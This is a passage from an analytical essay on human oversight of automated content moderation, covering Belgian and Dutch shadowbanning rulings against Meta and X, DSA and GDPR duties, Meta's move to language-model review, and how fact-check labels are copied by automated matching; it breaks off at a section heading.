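The judges also found that Meta had not performed its contract in good faith. It imposed the demotion more than six months after the last posts it objected to, gave only "repeated violations" as the reason, and never justified how long it lasted. From May 2021 Vandendriessche could still reach people by paying to advertise his posts. The judges gave this great weight because it created the impression that Meta only imposes sanctions that cost it nothing or even earn it money. A reviewer working under such a financial incentive would have had a reason to leave the demotion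 in place.

Vandendriessche claimed €91,696.20 and received €27,279.03. Of this, €26,779.03 was for advertisements he bought to reach his own followers during the demotion, and €500 was for damage to his reputation from warnings on his page and in Facebook's advertising library.

### Proving that a demotion has ended

The two sides also disagreed about whether the demotion was still in place. In the interim proceedings, Meta acknowledged that it had reduced the page's reach in February 2021 but said that no restriction remained (Hof van beroep Gent, 2022). The court was not convinced and ordered Meta to lift the demotion or pay €1,000 an hour, according to *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META* (Stolle, 2024).

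In 2024 the same court reached the opposite conclusion after studying the figures.

| Period | Average reach per post |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 89,345 |
| March to December 2021 (demotion in force) | 4,614 |
| 2022 | 24,284 |
| January to August 2023 | 21,199 |

Vandendriessche's reach had recovered after 2021, but only to about a quarter of its former level. Meta pointed out that in 2021 it had reduced political and social content in everyone's feed. The judges thought this could be part of the explanation, but admitted that they did not understand Facebook well enough to be sure. Only an expert investigation could settle the matter, and they declined to order one because he had not produced comparable figures for other politicians, such as his party colleagues, over the same years.

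That standard is hard for someone outside the company to meet. Meta had the figures for every politician's page, and the court had recognised that only Meta fully understood its algorithms. Even so, the ruling shows why a drop in reach is weak evidence of a hidden sanction by itself. If a ranking change cuts every politician's reach by two thirds, each will see roughly what they would see after a personal demotion.

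### Mekić v. X

On 11 October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch PhD student and privacy activist, shared a news story on X about criticism of an EU plan to scan private messages for child abuse images. His post contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's software flagged it as possible child exploitation and restricted his account, so his posts no longer appeared in search results or in the feeds of people who did not follow him. X did not tell him about the restriction, and he learned of it from other users who could not find his account.

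X lifted the restriction on 16 October, after a further review found that it had been a mistake, and did not tell Mekić that either. He had asked for his data and an explanation on 13 October. X replied in November with general references to its privacy policy, and its lawyer did not identify the post until January 2024. Mekić brought two cases, and the Amsterdam District Court ruled on them a day apart in July 2024.

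In the data protection case, X argued that the restriction was not an automated decision because people had set the parameters of the detection system. The Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024) rejected this, holding that the test is whether a person takes part in the decision to impose the restriction. There is human intervention only when somebody assesses the restriction, has the power to change it and takes all the relevant data into account. Under Article 22, then, oversight of the system as a whole cannot replace a person who reviews the individual case.

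The review on 16 October may have met this test. It corrected a mistake within five days, which is what oversight is for, but it came too late to change how X had made the original decision.

The court found that the restriction could affect Mekić significantly even though it had lasted only five days. He used the account for his professional profile, and being linked to child abuse could have had grave consequences, such as a report to an American child protection organisation and trouble entering the United States. X denied making any such report, and the court did not find that it had. This test looks broader than the one in Ghent because it counts a decision's possible effects as well as its actual ones. A false "child exploitation" label might therefore meet it where a false "spam" label would not.

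This court did not object to the automation itself either. X was entitled to restrict the account while it investigated, but should have told Mekić at once so that he could object.

The court ordered X to give Mekić his personal data in context, including who had received it, and to explain the automated decision. The explanation had to cover the factors behind the decision in enough detail for him to understand and contest it. X also had to disclose any reputation scores and labels on his account, and the account's entries in Guano, an internal system that lists every action taken on an account in chronological order. Mekić was not entitled to the algorithm itself. The court also rejected his request for information about blacklists because he could not show that he was on one. It set a penalty of €4,000 for each day X failed to comply.

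As Metikoš (2023) explains, lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of every automated decision or only of those within Article 22. The court required a significant effect for the right to apply, so someone whose demotion is minor may have no right to the reasoning behind it.

The second case concerned his paid subscription and the DSA. X argued that the DSA's duty to give reasons did not apply because it had restricted an account, not a particular post. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) rejected this because hiding an account also hides its posts. X had breached Article 17 because its messages did not explain what it had restricted or how to appeal. The court did not accept the number of posts on X as an excuse. It did not formally declare this breach, since Mekić by then knew the reasons. It did declare a breach of contract, ordered X to give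 him a working point of contact, and awarded him the $1.87 he had claimed for the days when his subscription did not work properly.

### What the log could reveal

X was slow to hand over the data. In August 2024 it offered Mekić some of it if he signed a confidentiality agreement, but he refused. According to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*, the court then upheld the penalties, finding that X could have complied but chose not to. X released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out. MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reports that Mekić had received only about 10% of his data.

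On 14 April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in his favour. The judges had read the unredacted notes and checked X's claim of trade secrecy section by section, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). X could not withhold the labels produced by its moderation, advertising and spam systems, because it had described only general risks. It could withhold employees' names, and it could give just the day of each automated action, because exact times might help bot operators work out how fast its defences respond.

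These exceptions probably do little to hinder anyone checking the oversight. A user needs to know whether a person reviewed the restriction, what the reviewer could see and what the reviewer changed, but doesn't need the reviewer's name. The day is enough to tell whether a restriction lasted five days or five months before somebody reviewed it. The log is therefore close to the record that organisations claiming human oversight should have, though it covers one account and X released it only under threat of daily fines.

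It took Mekić two and a half years to get this ruling on a five-day restriction. Claudia van Bruggen, the Dutch state secretary for justice, told parliament that the ruling took effect immediately, that the parties themselves must see to its enforcement, and that it applied existing law rather than reinterpreting it (van Bruggen, 2026, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*). The Dutch consumer and markets regulator had declined to act on Mekić's complaint, and she explained that a pending civil case can be one reason for such a refusal. Suing may therefore make a regulator less likely to investigate how the platform treats other users.

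### Notices, reasons and appeals under the DSA

The DSA covers many demotions that Article 22 does not. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* points out that Article 22 applies only to automated demotion, while Article 17 of the DSA also covers demotion by staff. Article 17 applies even if the demotion has no significant effect. The platform must tell the user what it restricted, on what facts and under which law or rule, whether it used automation, and how to appeal.

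But Article 17 applies only if the platform acts because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. A platform that demotes the school-water post under a rule against misinformation owes the parent an explanation, but it probably doesn't if its ranking model predicts that few people will click on a post about lead pipes. Meta's general reduction of political content in 2021 would be hard to bring under Article 17 for the same reason, although it may have reduced Vandendriessche's readership by tens of thousands per post.

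Under Article 16(6), platforms must handle reports of illegal content carefully and objectively, and must tell the people who made them if they used automation, but they need not have a person decide. Human involvement becomes mandatory at the next stage, when Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints about their moderation under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means.

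Users can only complain about a demotion they know of. They have at least six months from the day the platform informs them, but if it never does, the qualified staff never see the case. In *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (2024), the legal scholar Paddy Leerssen concluded that compliance with Article 17 seemed seriously lacking on major platforms. He also noted that Mekić's restriction was relatively easy to detect, since anyone could search for his name on the platform. A demotion in the feed can't be checked this way. Leerssen therefore expects users to need help from regulators, auditors and researchers with access to platforms' data. When he wrote, the European Commission was investigating whether Facebook and Instagram properly informed users about the demotion of political content.

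### How much must a supervisor see?

Article 20(6) does not specify whether staff must look at every complaint or may supervise software that handles most of them. The two readings can lead to very different results, as an example with invented numbers shows. A platform receives 100,000 complaints a day, of which 20,000 are justified. Its software accepts 14,000 of the justified complaints and rejects all the others, including 6,000 that are justified. Reviewers take five minutes per case and catch 80% of the mistakes in the cases they review.

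| What reviewers check | Reviewers needed (eight-hour days) | Wrongful rejections corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of the rejections | About 90 | 480 |
| Every rejection | About 900 | 4,800 |

The sample could still be useful. If reviewers noticed that the software ignored attached documents, engineers could fix the fault and rerun the old complaints. Without this follow-up, 92% of the people the software wrongly turned down would stay demoted.

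Platforms can argue that the legislators could have required staff to decide each complaint but instead wrote "under the supervision of". But the DSA's recital 58, which explains the article's purpose, states that complaint systems should be "subject to human review where automated means are used". The Amsterdam court's refusal to count the people who set the parameters as human involvement also weighs against this argument, though the court was applying a different law.

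The GDPR gives platforms a reason to choose the stricter reading. If an automated demotion significantly affects somebody, the reviewer must evaluate all the relevant data, including anything the user adds. A platform usually can't tell from a complaint whether the user's work depends on their reach, so the safest approach would be to have a person review every complaint the software would reject. That requires far more reviewers than checking a sample.

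The reviewer would also need the right material. For the school-water post, that means the post, its misinformation score, how far its reach has fallen, the rule the platform applied and the parent's copy of the test results. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that the appeal systems of Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain their appeals or submit supporting evidence. Under such a system, even a conscientious reviewer with plenty of time would have only the post and the score. Article 14 of the AI Act would rarely help, because most feeds fall outside it.

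Users who lose a complaint can take it to a certified out-of-court dispute body under Article 21 of the DSA. These bodies cannot make binding decisions, but they can give a second opinion on the same case, which provides an outside measure of how often a platform's reviewers are wrong. The measure would be skewed towards persistent users and contestable cases. It would also miss everyone who never learned of their demotion, as Mekić might not have if nobody had searched for his name.

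## Meta's replacement of human reviewers with AI

Meta is replacing people with language models for much of the routine first review of posts on Facebook and Instagram, and says the models make fewer mistakes. Some of its employees say that the models take down too much and that users now struggle to reach anyone who can correct a mistake. If they are right, the human review that the Ghent and Amsterdam courts looked for will depend on a shrinking number of staff.

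### The forced trial of 2020

Facebook and YouTube tried a cruder version of this in March 2020, when they sent reviewers home because of the pandemic and let software decide more cases alone. Brookings' *COVID-19 is triggering a massive experiment in algorithmic content moderation* called the shift a "forced experiment".

YouTube chose to accept more wrongful removals rather than remove fewer videos, according to its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). From April to June it took down 11.4 million videos (The Jakarta Post, *YouTube video removals soar as software enforces rules*, 2020), roughly twice as many as in the previous quarter. Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%.

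The reinstated videos made up only 1.4% of removals, but users appealed fewer than 3% of removals. Nobody knows how many of the unappealed removals were mistakes. If one in ten was, another 1.1 million videos wrongly stayed down.

Some of Facebook's figures rose and others fell. The table shows how many pieces of content the company acted on, according to Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020) and Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020).

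| Type of content | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
| Terrorism, Facebook | 6.3 million | 8.7 million |
| Violent and graphic, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million |
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | about 1 million | 479,000 |

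Rosen, then Facebook's vice president for integrity, said the company acted on more hate speech because its automated detection had improved in several languages. He said it acted on less suicide, self-injury and child exploitation content because it was short of reviewers, whom it relied on both to judge such posts and to improve the software that finds copies of them.

Appeals almost disappeared, since Facebook could not always offer them. On Instagram, the company restored 690 of about 440,000 posts it had removed as terrorist content in the first quarter, and 70 of about 389,000 in the second. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, concluded from figures like these that many wrongful removals had stayed in place. But on Facebook itself, the company restored 533,000 posts it had removed as terrorist content in the second quarter, apparently without any appeals.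 That was 6% of what it had acted on, up from 3% the quarter before. It may have found and reversed a faulty batch, so a company can catch some mistakes by looking for them instead of waiting for complaints.

The figures don't isolate the effect of losing reviewers. YouTube set its systems to catch more content at the same time, which would have caused more mistakes even if no reviewers had been away. Facebook expanded its detection software and brought some reviewers back before the quarter ended. People also presumably posted different things during lockdown. Some of the numbers were already changing sharply. Facebook's actions on suicide and self-injury content had dropped from 5 million to 1.7 million in the first quarter, when reviewers were away for only the last few weeks.

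Instagram offers somewhat better evidence, because its figures for suicide and self-injury fell when reviewers left and, Quartz reported, recovered when the reviewers returned, reaching 3.4 million in the last quarter of 2020. Quartz also reported a second problem, described by Facebook's content policy manager Varun Reddy. The software learned from moderators' decisions, so fewer decisions changed how well it worked over time.

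### Meta's plan and the cuts

The language models that Meta now uses can read context far better than the classifiers of 2020. By May 2025 Meta was saying that such models outperformed people in selected policy areas (WYSU, 2025). In March 2026 it announced that more advanced AI would take over much of its content enforcement "over the next few years", and that it would deploy each system once it consistently beat the current methods (Meta, 2026).

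According to the announcement, the new systems caught twice as many posts offering sexual services in early tests as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught before. People would still design and evaluate the systems and make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta thus plans to move most human work from reviewing individual cases to overseeing the systems that review them.

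The change soon looked faster than "a few years". *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta said in June that AI was already doing half of its content review. The Decoder's summary of Financial Times reporting, *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, applies the 90% target to review requests rather than staff, with AI handling that share for some types of content by the end of the year. That could mean far fewer than 90% of reviewers losing their jobs. The Financial Times expected savings of billions of dollars a year, but Meta disputes that cost is the reason.

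It is hard to tell how many reviewers have lost their jobs. Meta has long relied on thousands of outside contractors, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026). The largest documented cut came before the March announcement, when a contractor in Barcelona laid off 2,062 people in 2025 as its contract with Meta ended. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that a union is suing both companies, alleging that the layoffs were retaliation against workers for exercising their rights. More than half of the workers had begun legal action over pay discrimination. Israel's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* ("TikTok and Meta dismantle their moderation teams in Europe") (2026) describes further layoffs in Ireland and Spain, but adds that the platforms are moving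 part of the work elsewhere. Some of the lost European jobs have therefore gone to other people rather than to AI.

Meta also laid off about 8,000 of its own employees in May 2026, including some from the integrity teams that deal with abuse, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. The Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) found that executives had explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%. Hours before the May layoffs, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called off planning for a second round in November. Employees were in revolt, and internal data suggested that AI agents were not raising productivity as much as Meta had hoped.

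Those agents were meant to take over employees' daily work rather than judge posts, so their disappointing results are weak evidence about moderation. But the results do suggest that Meta was willing to plan large cuts before it knew whether the replacement worked.

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays accounts that Meta employees gave The Guardian in November 2026. The employees called the change in moderation "a mess" and said that the AI often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that broke no rule. One employee had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Another said that even people who knew someone at Meta found it hard to get help with a complicated case. An insider quoted by the Financial Times said that the models also shadow-banned harmless posts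 and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid rollout.

Meta replied that, in its latest tests, the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. It also said users could appeal.

### What the averages leave out

Meta's two figures are better evidence together than separately. Any system can find more violations by removing more borderline posts, as YouTube did in 2020, but it will then remove more innocent posts as well. A model that improves on both counts is telling the two apart better, at least on the posts in the test. (This assumes that "mistakes" means wrongful removals. If it also covers missed violations, the two figures partly measure the same thing.)

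But an average can improve while some users do worse. In this invented example, reviewers and the AI each judge the same posts.

| Language of the posts | Mistakes by reviewers | Mistakes by AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely spoken | 9,000 | 7,200 | −20% |
| Less widely spoken | 1,000 | 1,500 | +50% |
| All | 10,000 | 8,700 | −13% |

Meta's figures and its employees' complaints could both be accurate. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. Covering a language doesn't show that the AI understands local slang as well as a reviewer who grew up with it. Publishing the error rate for each language would do much to settle the dispute.

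Rare cases barely affect an average. Suppose one post in 20,000 is footage of a war crime that a witness uploaded as evidence. A random test of 100,000 posts would include about five, and the AI could remove them all without visibly changing its score. EFF warned in 2020 that automated filters often catch such evidence because they have trouble distinguishing it from terrorist propaganda.

People may disagree about what counts as a mistake in moderating political speech. *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) describes a May 2023 speech in which a Pakistani politician told parliament that public officials, including himself, should be hanged. Meta's software flagged a video of the speech 45 times. One reviewer thought the video broke the rules and another disagreed. Specialists decided to leave it up, and the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions,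 agreed. If an AI had removed the video, the specialists would have considered that a mistake, but the first reviewer would not have.

The test results depend on who labelled the test posts, which Meta does not appear to have disclosed. Meta's models learned from reviewers' past decisions, so if the correct answers came from a majority vote of similar reviewers, the AI would have an advantage over any single reviewer. It would reproduce the prejudices the reviewers have in common without making the errors caused by fatigue. A shared habit of reading one dialect as aggressive, for example, would not count as an error. If Meta's policy specialists supplied the answers, the test measured how well the AI applies Meta's interpretation of its rules, which doesn't establish that the removals were fair or lawful.

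The reviewers in the comparison may also have been easy to outperform. A typical contracted moderator judges hundreds of posts a day and has seconds for each. Meta could have tested the AI against people with more time, or measured what human oversight adds by comparing AI alone with AI plus people checking selected cases. Meta hasn't said how often its reviewers were wrong. If they were wrong in 10% of cases, the AI would still be wrong in 8.7%.

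Outsiders have little data of their own. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body set up under the DSA, overturned 70% of the 1,400 decisions it reviewed in which platforms had left up posts that users reported as hate speech, according to Euronews (2026). Users choose which disputes to bring, so 70% is not the platforms' general error rate. The figure also combines several platforms and does not separate decisions by people from those by AI. In disputes over account suspensions, the centre had enough evidence to assess fewer than 150 cases fully by the end of March 2026, and it had issued more than 7,000 default decisions in users' favour because platforms had not supplied the material, Courthouse News reported.

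### How much human review is worth keeping?

The best argument for fewer reviewers is probably that the job harms them. *Inside content moderation* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes how moderators in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines look at highly disturbing material under precarious conditions. EFF is generally sceptical of automated moderation, but says its primary benefit is sparing moderators this work. If an AI can recognise a video of a beheading as accurately as a person can, there is little reason to make a person watch it.

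AI also has advantages for users. It can act within seconds, before a threat or a scam spreads, and Meta can add capacity in any language when a crisis breaks out. Its decisions don't depend on which reviewer is on shift. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), the Oversight Board's co-chairs saw further potential benefits in Meta's plan, including fewer wrongful removals and better explanations to users.

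The benefit to workers is uncertain, however. HIIG points out that the cases left for people are often the most complex and distressing, so a smaller team could have a worse job. EFF adds that the people who train the models face much the same material. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) covers 12 existing clinical and research measures that a company could use to check whether its reviewers' mental health had improved.

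Meta has reasons to keep some reviewers even if AI makes fewer mistakes than people. A moderator who misunderstands a new slang word affects only the posts in her own queue, and a colleague may understand it, but a model can make the same mistake on every post that uses the word until somebody notices. Vargas Penagos describes the underlying problem, distribution shift, in which automated tools perform worse on content that differs from their training data. New slang and new conflicts constantly produce such content. Reviewers' decisions on it can become new training data, so Meta may damage its own models if it cuts too many reviewers, as Facebook seems to have done by necessity in 2020.

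The harm a moderation failure does also varies by place. APC, a network of internet rights groups, fears for South Asia, where online abuse has sometimes led very quickly to offline persecution. It points to X, where researchers counted 58% more uses of slurs against gay men after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and cut its safety teams. But X restored many banned accounts at the same time, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the staff cuts. APC acknowledges that moderation in such countries was already understaffed and slow when people did more of it.

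On balance, Meta has a good case for automating the review of routine and graphic material, and a much weaker one for cutting the people who handle appeals, cover smaller languages or check random samples of the AI's work. In its March announcement, Meta promised that people would keep a key role in appeals over disabled accounts. It also promised better ways to appeal mistakes, but did not say that a person would decide appeals about individual posts.

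Random checks would require few staff. If human reviewers are wrong 3% of the time in some language and the AI is wrong 5% of the time, Meta would need to check about 1,500 decisions by each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. For 80 languages, that comes to 240,000 checks. At five minutes a check, this is a year's work for about a dozen people, or three dozen if three people judge each post independently. Meta could do this without slowing its rollout, and could let outside experts in each language do the judging.

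### What EU law requires

The EU's 2021 terrorist content regulation is best known for requiring platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order. It also covers removals made without an order. If the authorities find that a service is exposed to terrorist content, the service must take its own measures against it. If those measures use technical tools, the service must provide safeguards, "in particular through human oversight and verification", to ensure accuracy and prevent the removal of material that isn't terrorist content.

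The regulation does not specify whether a person has to verify every removal. "Verification" suggests that someone looks at individual posts, but a platform could argue that checking a sample is enough. Based on Facebook's figures for spring 2020, verifying every removal would have meant checking about 95,000 posts a day worldwide. Checking a sample might have revealed the fault behind the 533,000 restored posts much sooner, as long as the sample was random and the reviewers could tell propaganda from reporting.

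Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, large platforms that host users' uploads may use software to block material that matches a copyrighted work. A person must review a decision to block or remove material only if the uploader complains, and the platform must deal with the complaint without undue delay. The software can therefore take down a parody of a song before anyone has looked at it.

The DSA similarly requires qualified staff to supervise the handling of complaints about moderation. It also requires platforms to publish figures on their moderation at least once a year, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Very large platforms must report twice a year and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. They must also state how many people moderate content in each of these languages, and describe the moderators' qualifications,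 training and support.

These reports should show whether Meta's cuts leave hardly any reviewers for Latvian or Maltese. They don't have to cover Arabic, Urdu or Burmese, which are not official EU languages. The error rates depend on how platforms count errors. If Instagram had counted only the removals it later reversed, its error rate for terrorist content in spring 2020 would have been about 0.02%, largely because nobody could appeal. None of these laws sets a minimum number of reviewers or a maximum error rate.

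### Time for the hard cases

A platform can comply with a rule on human review and still give its reviewers an impossible job. *Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026) reviews research on moderation that combines people and software, and identifies 14 factors that influence whether human involvement is meaningful. It is meant to help platforms and policymakers evaluate existing and planned arrangements. Mahlow notes that researchers still don't understand well enough what makes joint decisions good. The review also treats human expertise as necessary both in designing and training the software and in making individual decisions. Meta promises to keep experts in both roles, but that doesn't guarantee the remaining reviewers the conditions they need.

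Time is one such condition, and reviewers need more of it per case once AI handles the easy ones. Suppose that 80% of cases are easy and take ten seconds each, while 20% are hard and take two minutes. The average is 32 seconds, so a reviewer can clear 900 cases in eight hours. If AI takes over all the easy cases, she can clear only 240, because each remaining case takes two minutes. Automating 80% of the cases therefore saves only a quarter of the review time. A company that cut its reviewers by 80% to match would leave each of them about half a minute for a two-minute decision.

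The reviewers would then probably approve whatever the AI suggested, as people in the experiments on AI verdicts often did when checking took effort. To find out whether this is happening at Meta, a regulator would need to know how long reviewers spend on each type of case, not just how many reviewers there are.

### The Oversight Board's unfinished principles

When Meta announced its plan in March, the Oversight Board called for independent oversight of the transition and for enough data to judge how well the systems perform. It also wanted safeguards against bias and invented facts, and asked whether such a system could protect human rights in a crisis.

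On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research that should lead to guidance for the whole industry. The Board had not yet issued the "key principles" mentioned in the full title and was still inviting public comments. It asked how platforms should choose which cases go to human reviewers, how well language models handle less widely spoken languages, and how outsiders could test and audit the systems.

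The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so it may have seen evidence missing from the company's public statements. Its report would be most useful if it included error rates by language and type of content, and explained who decided what the right answers were.

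## Professional fact-checkers and automated matching

Meta uses AI for much of its routine moderation, but it still pays outside journalists in many countries to decide whether posts are true. Software then copies each verdict to other posts that seem to make the same claim. For most of the posts that carry a verdict, nobody has checked that it fits.

### From one post to many

Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, a report to the EU on the second half of 2025, describes how software proposes posts for checking, based on signals such as how fast a post is spreading and whether users have reported it as false. The proposals appear in a dashboard, but the fact-checkers choose what to investigate and can also pick posts they found themselves. They then rate a post as false, altered, partly false, missing context, satire or true.

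Meta adds a notice to the rated post with a link to the fact-checker's article. It sharply reduces the reach of false and altered posts, and reduces that of partly false posts less. Pages that repeatedly share false or altered content can also lose recommendations and advertising income. Matching software looks for posts identical or nearly identical to the rated one, and automatically labels and demotes those too.

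In Baum and Laux's terms, the fact-checker is a gate for the first label, which can't appear without a rating. Copies of the post can then be labelled without another human decision. Meta may also demote a post before anyone has checked it. It did this with a digitally altered video that it had referred to fact-checkers, and the Oversight Board concluded that Meta should have done more to get the video checked.

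Fact-checkers have limited power over the posts they check. In *From moderation to chaos*, Cazzamatta studied 2,053 debunking articles from 16 of Meta's partners in Europe and Latin America and interviewed 30 experts. The partners never had the authority to take posts down. Platforms removed the content in only about 30% of cases and often left the rest online without a label.

### How far a verdict travels

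In the second half of 2025, Meta put fact-checking labels on over 17 million pieces of Facebook content created in Europe, using over 120,000 articles, or about 140 posts per article. The labels were probably spread unevenly, with a few popular hoaxes accounting for thousands each. In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) puts the EU total for all of 2025 at 49.34 million and gives automated matching as the most likely reason for the scale.

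The amount of labelled content may be falling. EDMO's *Top ten disinformation stories in the EU* cites Meta's figure of over 68 million pieces of content labelled on Facebook and Instagram in the second half of 2023. But that figure counts all labelled content viewed by people in the EU, including posts from elsewhere, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

Labels seem to change what people do. In most European countries, people abandoned about half of their attempts to share a labelled Facebook post, though some would have changed their minds anyway. A working paper led by researchers at Sciences Po in Paris, described in Indicator's *An 18 month study found that fact checking on Facebook reduced engagement*, provides better evidence. One of the researchers worked for 18 months as a fact-checker at the French news agency AFP and collected data on 944 hoax narratives. The team compared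 hoaxes AFP checked with similar ones it didn't, and found that the programme can reduce the reach of false posts. Part of the drop may come from users' own choices rather than demotion. The comparison is also imperfect because AFP left some claims unchecked for lack of evidence, and such claims may spread differently.

### Where the programme still runs

Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025 and replaced it with Community Notes, which users write and rate. The programme continues elsewhere. According to XYZ's *Meta's fact-checking U-turn*, it has partners in over 100 countries. Indicator reports that Meta renewed many of their contracts until the end of 2026, often for significantly less money.

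Meta's use of fact-checkers may not last. Its *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, announces tests in 16 Latin American countries, where the company will move away from fact-checkers once it is confident that the notes work. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to keep both fact-checkers and notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

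The American exit also affects users elsewhere. Mündges, who coordinates the European network of fact-checkers, writes that Meta discourages partners from labelling posts by publishers outside their own country. A false story from an American publisher can therefore circulate in Europe without a label.

### Two hundred wrong labels

The accuracy of matching depends on its precision, the share of matched posts that really do make the claim the fact-checker rated. Suppose a fact-checker correctly rates one post as false, and the software matches it to 10,000 others with a precision of 98%. Then 9,800 labels are right and 200 are wrong, though no person has looked at any of the 200 posts. (The 98% is invented. Meta says it periodically monitors how its fact-checking systems perform, but that is not the same as publishing an error rate.)

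The parent's post about lead in the school's water could easily be among the 200. A hoax might claim that every school in the county has poisoned water, and a fact-checker might phone the county and rate it false. If both posts use the same photo of a brown tap, the software could treat the parent's true report as another copy of the hoax.

Meta could make the matching stricter, but it would then miss more copies. If a stricter setting found only 7,000 posts with a precision of 99.5%, wrong labels would fall from 200 to 35, but 2,835 copies of the hoax would lose their labels. A false post that the matching misses can spread widely without review. The Oversight Board describes a video of supposed destruction in Haifa that closely resembled one AFP had already identified as false and AI-generated. Six users reported it, but neither Meta nor a fact-checker reviewed it, and it got more than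 700,000 views.

It might be better to have a person check the matches in groups. Many of the 10,000 posts will be exact copies, so the whole set might contain only 300 different combinations of picture and text. At 30 seconds each, someone could check all 300 in two and a half hours. That is too much work for a hoax with five copies, but reasonable for a verdict about to affect 10,000 people's posts. Meta already accepts this principle in Community Notes, where it asks contributors whether a note also fits near-identical posts before adding it to those posts.

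A mistake by the fact-checker would do more damage than a mistake in matching, because all 10,000 labels would be wrong. It would also be easier to correct, since changing one rating could clear them all. Two hundred bad matches to a correct rating have to be found separately, unless they share a cause that engineers can fix.

### Satire, corrections and facts that change

Matching compares what posts contain, but whether a post is misleading can depend on who posted it, why and when.

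With satire, for example, the same words can be a joke on a comedy page and a false accusation on the page of someone who believed them. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, mentions an AFP check of voter fraud accusations in New York that had started as satire. Meta's "satire" rating adds a link to the fact-check on Facebook without a warning label, which suits the comedy page but is too weak for the sincere post. If the fact-checker rates the sincere post false, the matching software may also put a warning on the joke.

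Corrections cause the opposite problem. A newspaper exposing a fake photo will usually print the photo, perhaps with "fake" written across it. Software that mainly compares images will then classify the correction as another copy of the fake.

Facts can also change after a fact-checker has rated a claim. Suppose the first test of the school's water finds no lead, and a fact-checker rates a post about lead as false. Two days later, a second test finds some. The same claim is now true, but the software will keep labelling it until someone changes the rating. Meta acknowledges in its misinformation policy, as quoted by Loyola University Chicago, that "what is true one minute may not be true the next minute". Meta uses this to explain why it doesn't simply ban misinformation, but it is also a good reason to recheck old ratings on developing stories.

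### Disputing a label

Publishers dispute a rating with the organisation that gave it. The *Policy for Corrections* (2024) of StopFake, a Ukrainian partner of Meta, allows a dispute if the publisher has corrected the post or can show with convincing evidence that the fact-checkers were wrong. Most requests come after a correction, when StopFake can remove the marking.

Neither ground quite fits a bad match. The parent has nothing to correct, and the fact-checker's article about the county's schools is accurate. What has gone wrong is the link between the two, which belongs to Meta. Fact-checkers can report such faults to Meta through a support form, so a conscientious one would pass the complaint on, but that adds a step while the post is losing its audience. (In the EU, the parent could also complain to Meta about the demotion under Article 20 of the DSA.)

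Published figures on appeals suggest that speed is a serious problem. From July to December 2025, Meta demoted over 7.2 million pieces of Facebook content in Europe as likely misinformation. Users appealed against over 120,000 of these demotions, and Meta restored 11,823. It is unclear how many demotions came from a fact-checker's rating, an automated match or a software prediction.

| Country | Appeals (at least) | Restored | Median time to decide |
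|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 26,000 | 2,408 | 65 days |
| Germany | 16,000 | 1,121 | 28 days |
| Spain | 14,000 | 1,494 | 56 days |
| France | 13,000 | 1,479 | 10 days |
| Poland | 7,900 | 778 | 5 days |
| Netherlands | 3,200 | 316 | 2 days |

The median time was between five and six days in most countries, but longer in Italy, Germany, Spain and France, which accounted for more than half of all appeals. Even five days is too late for most news. In Italy, a typical successful appeal may have restored a post after people had stopped looking for it.

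About one appeal in ten succeeded, but that doesn't tell us the system's error rate, because fewer than 2% of demotions led to an appeal. If the 200 people with wrong labels appealed at that rate, only three or four would appeal. They would probably appeal more often than people who had shared a real hoax, though it's hard to guess how much more.

### The attack on the Kyiv monastery

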